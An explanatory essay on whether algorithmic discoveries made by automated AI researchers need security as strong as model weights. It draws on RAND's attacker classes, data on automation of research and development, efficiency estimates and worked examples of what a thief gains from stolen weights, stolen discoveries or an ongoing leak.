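# Do discoveries made by automated AI researchers need the same protection as model weights?

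## Model weights, algorithmic discoveries and automated research

Companies that train advanced AI models keep two kinds of secrets: the model's weights, which are a very large file of numbers, and knowledge of how to train models well, such as which designs work, how to clean the data and where computing power is wasted. Security rules for AI developers have focused on the weights. But AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces the knowledge, and a large developer may have thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) running experiments at once. Security researchers have only recently begun to study whether the results of these experiments need protection as strong as the weights do.

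Suppose an attacker gets into an AI company's network. The model's weights are on guarded servers, and the attacker finds no way to move several terabytes out unnoticed. But an ordinary shared drive holds the notes of a research project that the model itself carried out over the past month. The notes cover four hundred experiments on the training process and include a summary page listing the six changes that worked. The attacker can copy that page in a second or photograph the screen, and the instructions on it may help someone build a better model.

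### Weights and discoveries

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can then run the model. An algorithmic discovery is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, calls this an "algorithmic insight" and includes both the idea and the working code that applies it. The study excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change), unless a company has built the public idea into a proprietary implementation. Weights and discoveries overlap a little in practice,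 because a thief who has the weights can also infer some of the methods used to produce them.

Two quantities help to put a size on a discovery. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of computing power, relative to a baseline. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency:

E = C × S

If a laboratory with 10,000 chips finds a way to reach the same test score with half the computation, it doubles S, and its effective compute becomes that of 20,000 chips at the old efficiency. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, per year, which they round to three. Physical training compute for the leading models has meanwhile grown about fivefold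 a year, so effective compute has grown roughly fifteenfold a year.

On that trend, a discovery that doubles software efficiency equals about eight months of the whole field's algorithmic progress. This estimate is rough because the trend averages large and small gains over a decade and stops in 2023, well before AI agents did much of the research.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort discoveries by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Some improve the model before or during its main training run; the best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind most of today's large language models. Post-training discoveries apply to an existing base model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Inference discoveries make a finished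 model run more cheaply or answer better. In quantization, for example, the developer stores each weight with less numerical precision so that the model fits on less hardware.

How hard a discovery is to guard depends on four of its properties:

- Size. A new way of wording prompts fits in a sentence or two, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. One person can memorise the first.
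- Access. A small team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers and support staff across the company know them, and each of those people is a possible leak.
- Medium. The discovery may live in source code, a design document, a slide deck, the weights, or somebody's head, and each of these calls for a different method of theft.
- Observability. Outsiders can sometimes work out a technique from a product's answers, speed or published scores. A subtle training trick may leave no trace at all.

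A discovery's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it can be applied to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage before others find it or something better replaces it. This can be weeks or years.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between a discovery's value and its size. Participants in their expert workshop pointed out that the core of the transformer is compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A discovery also usually exists in more than one place. A training recipe can exist at once as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, and a thief needs only one of the three.

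### Attackers and security levels

Most discussion of AI security now uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report RAND (2024) wrote when the main worry was the weights file. At least one leading model of its day had already leaked permanently. The report's central framework ranks attackers in operational capacity classes. Each class is defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and has a matching security level that should withstand it.

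| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Who this includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | WSL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | WSL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | WSL3 |
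| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | WSL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | WSL5 |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against a senior researcher who turns to theft costs about as much as defending against ten outside professionals. Such a researcher has little money or hacking skill but a great deal of access. OC4 and OC5 differ mainly in priority. The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for the handful of targets they want most.

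The 2024 report labelled its levels SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed them weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from their own five insight security levels, which build on the 2024 levels and apply to discoveries.

To decide what belongs in each level, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including AI company staff and government security specialists, and listed 38 ways attackers could gain access to weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. For example, eight methods scored 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for state attackers, so the defences against them belong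 only in the top two levels.

The scores are rounded judgements, which RAND describes as a centre of mass of opinion rather than an average. Its experts agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 can do and much less about OC4 and OC5. This matters because people worried about the theft of frontier AI usually have governments in mind, and the scheme has the least public evidence about them. If anything, the scores may be too low, because several national security experts told RAND that most attacks by well-funded states never come to light.

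RAND gave two reasons why its 2024 report covered weights and not discoveries. First, weights are the product of everything a developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing (a reported $78 million in training costs for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023), and a thief who has them needs little more than a description of the model's architecture and hardware to run it on. Second, weights are easier to defend. They fill terabytes, and hardly anyone at the company needs to read the whole file, so the company can put it behind an interface that resists copying. The architecture is far smaller, many researchers and engineers need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. RAND called the secrecy of architecture, training data and source code crucial but left it outside the scope of the report.

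The first reason is about value, and the second is about what a defender can realistically do. The second is a reason to expect that a company will get less protection for each dollar it spends on securing discoveries, but not a reason to think that discoveries matter less.

### A discovery made by a machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows with measured results what an AI system can add to this stock of know-how. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *AlphaEvolve*. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores any version of it. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, then keeps the promising ones as material for the next round.

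One of the tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training a language model is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The low-level code that does this, called a kernel, cuts each grid into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the tile size than the one Google's engineers had, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

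In RAND's terms, this is a small training discovery that an outsider would struggle to observe, and it probably transfers badly to a rival with different chips. On the eight-month doubling trend, a 1% saving equals about three and a half days of average progress in the field. Nobody would mount a billion-dollar operation to steal that. But about seventy savings of the same size would double software efficiency if they stacked, and an automated system that needs days to find each one can run many searches in parallel. The case for protecting automated research therefore depends at least as much on the accumulated discoveries as on any single major one.

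AlphaEvolve also had a good deal of human help. People chose the problem and wrote the test.

### How far automation has gone

A fully automated researcher is an AI system that carries out AI research, from idea through experiment to write-up, with little or no human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, two leading American developers, claims to have one, but in September 2026 both published figures on how close they had come.

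Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, one of the measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, rates the company's own AI research and development on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

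The 26% figure warrants caution because Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-made work carries a risk. The index also covers coding and testing as well as research, so the figure does not necessarily reflect Claude's share of discoveries. The volume of work is easier to grasp. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions over the month.

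OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a job title rather than a scale to describe the company's progress, announcing that it now has an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision, by March 2028.

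The company's usage data also show that an agent-workday is not yet worth a researcher's day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although in June agent effort had still been below the human total. Agents still rarely did high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successful runs needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian report on the same data. More recently, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

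Progress has been fastest on tasks where a machine can check the answer, as it could for AlphaEvolve, rather than on tasks like choosing what to study, which have no answer to check against. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

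The companies reported all of these figures about themselves. In November, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending some eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its main estimate is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI assistance.

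The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about twelve times as productive. Measured progress has only doubled, or at most tripled, which suggests that people overrate the help they get, that much of what they now produce faster was never what limited progress, or probably both.

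METR's researchers also understood that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic staff described "signs of life". They were concerned that the acceleration could begin to compound, with AI-made discoveries producing better automated researchers. For now, then, most of what is described as machine-made discovery is joint work, in which people pick the direction and agents supply much of the code and the experiments. The agents often run on unreleased models. Companies commonly use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to participants in a workshop reported in *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University. The models behind the latest speed-up at Anthropic were still unreleased when METR wrote.

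Anthropic already treats some of this know-how as worth hiding. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. It said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this by writing that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

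## What a thief can do with a stolen discovery

A rival who obtained the information Anthropic removed from METR's report would still have to train a model with it, whereas a thief with stolen weights and enough chips to run them can use the model the same day, adapt it with further training and sell access to it, all without doing any research. But a thief who steals a better training method or network design can use it in several generations of their own models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a generative advantage. They argue that this makes some discoveries strategically more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model.

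If a rival had stolen the core techniques of reinforcement learning from human feedback before researchers published them in 2017, it would have had no new model to deploy. But it could have used them to make every later generation of its language models much easier to use and better behaved.

This example is weaker than it looks because the stolen technique became useful only after anyone could read the paper describing it. Language models were still small in 2017, and Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that human-feedback training would plausibly have been a waste of time even on models like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A thief would have gained more by stealing the later know-how for applying the method to large language models before OpenAI published it in 2022.

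Using a stolen training method also takes computing power, data and skilled engineers. A thief without these can still sell the method to someone who has them, or use it to fix a specific weakness, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and test runs, and outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A thief with the full training method for V3 could have skipped a good deal of research but would still have needed the chips.

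Post-training discoveries are much easier for a thief to use. A small team can apply a fine-tuning method or a better way of prompting to a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times would. Of the discoveries a thief could steal, these come closest to model weights in how quickly they can be used.

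### A worked example

In an illustrative example, the leader has 100 units of physical compute and a software efficiency of 10, which gives 1,000 units of effective compute. The thief has 25 units and an efficiency of 4, which gives 100. If the thief steals every discovery the leader has and gets the full benefit, its efficiency rises to 10 and its effective compute to 250. To reach 250 through hardware alone, it would have had to buy another 37.5 units.

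But a discovery may do less for a developer with less compute. Suppose the thief gets only half of the gain at its smaller scale, measured in logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. The full gain is a factor of 10/4, or 2.5, so the thief's gain is the square root of 2.5, or about 1.58, and it ends up with 158 units.

| What the thief steals | Effective compute behind the best model it can run | Effective compute for training its next model |
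|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The leader's weights | 1,000, at once | 100 |
| Every discovery, full benefit | 250, after a training run | 250 |
| Every discovery, half the benefit | 158, after a training run | 158 |

At the moment of the theft, the weights are worth far more to this thief. On these assumptions, the discoveries could be worth more than the weights only to a thief with more hardware than the leader. If the thief gets the full benefit of the discoveries, its next model has 10 times the thief's compute behind it, just as the leader's present model has 10 times the leader's. A thief with 200 units of compute and an efficiency of 4 would start at 800. The weights would lift it to 1,000, but the discoveries would take its next model to 2,000, twice the leader's level.

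Stolen weights have little effect on the figure in the last column. The true figure would be somewhat above 100, because the thief can infer some of the leader's methods from the weights and train its own models on the stolen model's answers. But the thief would have to steal again to keep up with the leader's next model.

### Discoveries that need scale

Most estimates of efficiency use a single multiplier for every scale. If that were right, the thief in the example would get all 250 units. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If an old method needs an amount of compute C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only C/f, the multiplier is f. They measured f at different values of C.

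In one study, researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the activation function or the way the model tracks word order. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. On a logarithmic scale, the actual gain was about two-thirds of that prediction, so a thief with a list of techniques should expect a smaller total gain than the individual results suggest. If AlphaEvolve's 1% savings overlapped to the same degree, it would take about a hundred of them to double efficiency, not seventy.

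Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (individual weights), and found that the efficiency gap widened with scale. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If the trend is extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by changing how they divided compute between larger models and more training data, and this gain also depends on scale. Measured in logarithms, the two changes make up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain. In a tiny experiment of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the same decade of progress might give only a 20-fold gain.

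These results allow a rough check on the assumption that the thief gets half the benefit. In the paper's extrapolation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would get a multiplier about 1.6 times smaller. If the stolen factor of 2.5 came entirely from discoveries this sensitive to scale, the thief would gain a factor of just over 1.5 and reach about 155 units, close to the 158 in the example. Most techniques in the study seem to work about equally well at every size, so half the benefit is close to a worst case for a thief with a quarter of the leader's compute. For a thief with a hundredth of it, the multiplier would shrink about fivefold, and a method that helped the leader would make the thief's model worse.

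This check relies on a very long extrapolation, from experiments that, as Epoch AI points out, used at most 10^18 operations to models trained with tens of thousands of times more. Scale dependence may itself change over that range. The study also covers no innovations after 2023 and includes no experiments on training data or post-training, which have produced much of the recent progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the finding as conclusive and sets out an extreme version of it, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In this version, a better algorithm helps only if the developer has spare compute to use it, so a thief whose methods were already good enough for its hardware would gain nothing from stealing better ones. But the paper also suggests another reading, that developers found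 methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up compute at the time. If so, researchers working with a fixed amount of compute might find more discoveries that work at that scale, and these would lose less of their value when a thief used them.

Some techniques even seem to help small developers more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes advances that help mainly at high compute from those that help at any scale, and reports tests of both on language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two techniques for reducing the resources used by attention, the step in which a transformer relates each word to the others, made training less efficient in the smaller model (multiplying efficiency by 0.67 and 0.52) and made little difference in the larger one (0.93 and 0.96). This is consistent with their benefits depending on scale. But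 a combination of three techniques that should help at any scale multiplied efficiency by 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger. Two model sizes and short training runs cannot establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to assume that a smaller developer always benefits less.

The two groups also disagree about particular techniques, such as the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model activates only part of its network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues treat this design as a constant twofold gain, while Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 7 to 11 times and expect it mainly in very large models. How much a thief could expect to benefit from this one well-known design could therefore differ several-fold depending on which estimate is right.

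How much a thief gains depends on what it wants to build and how much compute it has. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates statistically how much of the difference in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, comes from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own technology and the particular model. For the best models, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. Among smaller models, the developer matters a great deal. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

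A thief trying to match the leader's best model would therefore gain less from discoveries than one who wants a cheap model of moderate ability. But the 80–90% figure does not mean that discoveries contribute only the remaining 10–20% of a leading model's ability, because it comes from comparing developers and hardly reflects methods that all those in the sample already use, such as the transformer. A new method that only the leader has could matter much more.

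Microsoft's factor of 60 also reflects more than secret methods. The developer effects in Mertens and colleagues include the benefits of high-quality datasets and larger "teacher" models, and Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written. Someone who stole only a description of the method would still need the data or the teacher. Efficiency also varied widely within each company. After adjusting for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, so a developer's know-how does not improve all its models equally.

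### How fast efficiency improves

The thief would also have improved without stealing anything, so the time saved by the theft depends on the normal pace of progress. RAND takes its figure of about threefold a year from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a similar rate of about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

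Newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of capability to compare 179 models that had not all been run on the same tests. Epoch AI gives the paper's main estimate as a sixfold gain a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. The paper tracks the least training compute that has produced a model with a given score, and finds that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. The 16 is the median across score levels and the 60 is a weighted average.

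In the worked example, the thief needs a 2.5-fold gain to reach the leader's present efficiency. At a yearly gain of g, that takes log(2.5)/log(g) years without any theft:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to improve 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 10 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training, many tests | 6× | 6 months |
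| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 4 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60× | Under 3 months |

Faster progress makes a year's worth of discoveries more valuable, but it also lets a follower close any given gap sooner. The last two rows apply only to a follower that can learn from released models.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only the main training run and predates the recent growth in post-training. MIRI's figures measure how quickly the compute needed for an existing level of ability falls after someone has reached it. Followers can catch up quickly because a leading model can produce good training data for smaller ones. The effect of better methods on the best models is harder to measure, because it requires knowing how well old methods would have done with today's compute, and nobody has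 run that experiment at full scale.

The data are also thin. MIRI's yearly gains at individual score levels range from about twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and some are based on only two or three models. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that the result depended on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection. But newer models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at the tests, and reasoning models spend more compute on each answer, which a measure of training compute leaves out. The author expects the overall figure to be about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter post is about tenfold, with an interval of 2 to 50.

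It is also unclear how much of this progress comes from discoveries short enough to write on a page. The same post argues that better training data may account for most of it. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate much of it with other models and spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A thief who copied a new method of selecting data without the dataset would save time but might have to pay to repeat much of the work.

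### How soon rivals find the same thing

Heavy protection for a discovery achieves little if a rival would soon find it anyway. OpenAI previewed o1, an early reasoning model that worked through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with openly downloadable weights and competitive test scores. Leading developers are also generally close to one another. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress.

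If a training discovery stayed secret for only four months, a thief could do much less with it. Preparing and completing a large training run can take that long, so the method might be common knowledge before the thief's new model was ready. Timing would matter less for post-training techniques, because the thief could apply them to a model it already has.

But o1 is a poor guide to discoveries that stay inside a company. Its release showed every competitor that training a model to reason at length worked, and gave them something to aim for. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* calls this a "proof-of-concept effect", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Competitors get no such signal from a better way to filter training data, so they may not know there is anything to look for.

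The four months are also the time between the two releases. The time between the two discoveries could have been longer, because OpenAI must have had the main techniques behind o1 for some time before September 2024, or shorter, if DeepSeek had its own method well before January.

A rival can build a model that scores about as well as a leading one without finding the same method. It can use more compute, try a different technique or train on the leading model's answers. Epoch AI considers DeepSeek's quick progress less surprising if DeepSeek relied heavily on training on another model's answers. In that case, some of OpenAI's methods may have stayed secret after DeepSeek released R1, and a thief could still have gained from stealing them.

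Researchers can measure how long a secret lasted only after it has come out. Averages over known cases therefore leave out the discoveries that matter most here, those that nobody outside the company has found yet, which are likely to include the longest-lived. The developer advantages that Mertens and colleagues found over two and a half years suggest that some know-how does not spread quickly. However, their statistical model assumes that each developer's advantage stays constant over the period, so the results cannot show how long any one secret lasts.

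Forecasts of how quickly smaller developers catch up have a similar gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes for simplicity that efficiency gains benefit every developer. It grants that secret innovations could slow followers substantially, but predicts that they will catch up in the long run as long as some progress remains shared. That may be too late to matter to a company deciding what to protect over the next year or two.

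Scale dependence also makes independent rediscovery harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method which transforms large models may look modest or even harmful in a small experiment, so a developer with little compute could test it and discard it. The opposite mistake is also common. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on the main training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. A leading developer's records show which ideas survived the large tests, and a rival with a quarter of the compute would struggle to run those tests itself. A scale-dependent discovery is therefore less valuable to the thief at first, but it can stay valuable for longer. The records of failed large runs are also worth stealing, because the thief could use them to avoid spending its smaller budget on the same failures.

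## Whether stolen discoveries pass on the speed-up from automated research

The thief in the worked example above could jump forward once, but the theft did not change how fast it progressed afterwards. Automated research may let a thief also gain some of the leader's speed. If AI systems do much of the leader's research, its software could improve several times faster than that of a rival relying mainly on people. Any discoveries the rival copied would then soon be out of date.

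### The feedback loop

If a developer finds a method that doubles its software efficiency, it can use the same chips to train a more capable model, or a smaller one that is as good as the old model but needs less compute, so that more copies can run at once. Either way, it has more AI labour for research. Its agents write better code, choose more promising experiments or run more of them at once, so they find the next improvement sooner. The developer builds that improvement into its next model, which it then uses for further research.

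Discoveries also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that fully automating AI research could set off a rapid acceleration in software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, builds on that work and measures the balance between the two effects with a parameter r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI did all the research, software progress on a fixed stock of chips would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

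The threshold is 1 because each doubling of efficiency is assumed to double the amount of research the same chips can do. Each doubling also requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If one doubling takes eight months and r is 1.5, the next takes about 6.4 months and the one after about five. If r is 0.7, the next takes almost eleven months.

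A thief could benefit from the leader's automated research even if r were well below 1, because automation can make the leader several times faster than its rivals without making it faster every year.

### Stock, flow and researcher

A thief can copy all of the leader's existing discoveries in one theft, but the copy starts to go out of date immediately. To get later discoveries too, the thief has to keep its access, for example through a bribed employee or a compromised messaging account. The automated researcher that makes the discoveries is mainly a model, so stealing it means stealing the weights, preferably along with the software that lets the model plan and run experiments.

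*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes how well a system can help build a better successor from how much earlier work is available to it. Shared methods and results reduce the work each researcher has to repeat, so a mediocre researcher with the leader's notes may get further than an excellent one without them.

Most security planning treats theft as a single event, which suits weights better than discoveries. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, gives weights and discoveries separate security levels and measures the loss of discoveries by the month. A company meets a discovery level if it can be 95% confident that an attacker of the matching class will get at most 1 of the 10 most useful kilobytes of text or code from the past month. Dean also expects a lead in AI-assisted research to compound, which would give companies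 a stronger reason to improve their security as automation advances.

### A year after the theft

This illustrative model uses assumed growth rates. The leader and the thief both start the year with a software efficiency of 1. Over the year, the leader's efficiency grows tenfold. The thief's grows threefold without automated research, or fivefold if the thief runs the leader's automated researcher on less compute. If the theft is ongoing, the thief receives every new discovery two months late and makes none of its own.

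| What the thief steals | Thief's efficiency after 12 months | How far ahead the leader is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, once | 5 | 10 / 5 = 2.0 times |
| Discoveries, once | 3 | 10 / 3 = 3.3 times |
| Discoveries, once, including a recipe that gives the thief its own automated researcher after three months | 3^(3/12) × 5^(9/12) = 4.4 | 10 / 4.4 = 2.3 times |
| Every new discovery, two months late | 10^(10/12) = 6.8 | 10 / 6.8 = 1.5 times |

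A stolen recipe for building an automated researcher is therefore worth almost as much as the researcher itself, if the thief can build one within three months. If building it took six months, the leader would be 2.6 times ahead.

The thief with the continuing leak does best after a year. For about the first six and a half months, the thief with stolen weights is closer to the leader, but the leader's advantage over that thief keeps growing, to 2 times after one year and 4 times after two. The leader's advantage over the thief with the leak stays at about 1.5 times. A lasting leak can therefore be worth more than one theft of weights, even though each month's leak may be only a few pages.

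How much more depends on the delay. If the leader improves g-fold a year and the thief is d months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of g^(d/12):

| Delay | Leader improves 3× a year | 10× a year | 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

At tenfold growth, the leak is more useful than the stolen weights after a year only if the delay is shorter than about 3.6 months. Security measures that only delay a leak by two or three months could therefore remove much of its advantage.

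The faster the leader improves, the further behind a given delay puts the thief. In Dean's scenario, the leading Chinese company is about six months behind its American rival before it steals that company's weights. A six-month lag in software would put it 1.7 times behind a leader improving threefold a year, and 5.5 times behind one improving thirtyfold. But what a thief takes in a single theft also goes out of date sooner when the leader improves faster. If the leader built a better automated researcher after the theft, and its growth rose to thirtyfold a year as a result, a thief still using the old one would be six times behind after a year.

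### Compute, retraining and the use of stolen results

Assuming that both sides start at the same efficiency favours the theft of weights over the theft of discoveries. In the earlier worked example, the thief began 2.5 times behind. If it stole only the weights and then improved fivefold, it would end the year 5 times behind. Stolen discoveries could close the initial gap, leaving it 3.3 times behind even without automated research. The two thefts leave the thief equally far behind at the end of the year if it starts about 1.7 times behind. The true break-even point is probably somewhat higher, because the thief can also learn from the stolen model and close some of the initial gap that way.

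Fivefold growth is also a high estimate for a thief with much less compute than the leader. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of compute. A thief with a quarter of the leader's compute would then progress half as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 10^(1/2) = 3.2-fold a year, barely more than the threefold growth without automation. For fivefold growth, having 75% less compute would have to slow the thief's research by only 30%. This is possible if large groups of agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden's model includes such diminishing returns to parallel labour as a parameter.

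Stealing the leading lab's discoveries would save a thief experimental compute that stealing the weights of its automated researcher would not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. A thief with the leader's weights would still have to run its own experiments, but having the leader's results would let it skip many of them.

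Running the agents is also expensive. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. A thief with 500 researchers would need about $300,000 a day to match that level of spending.

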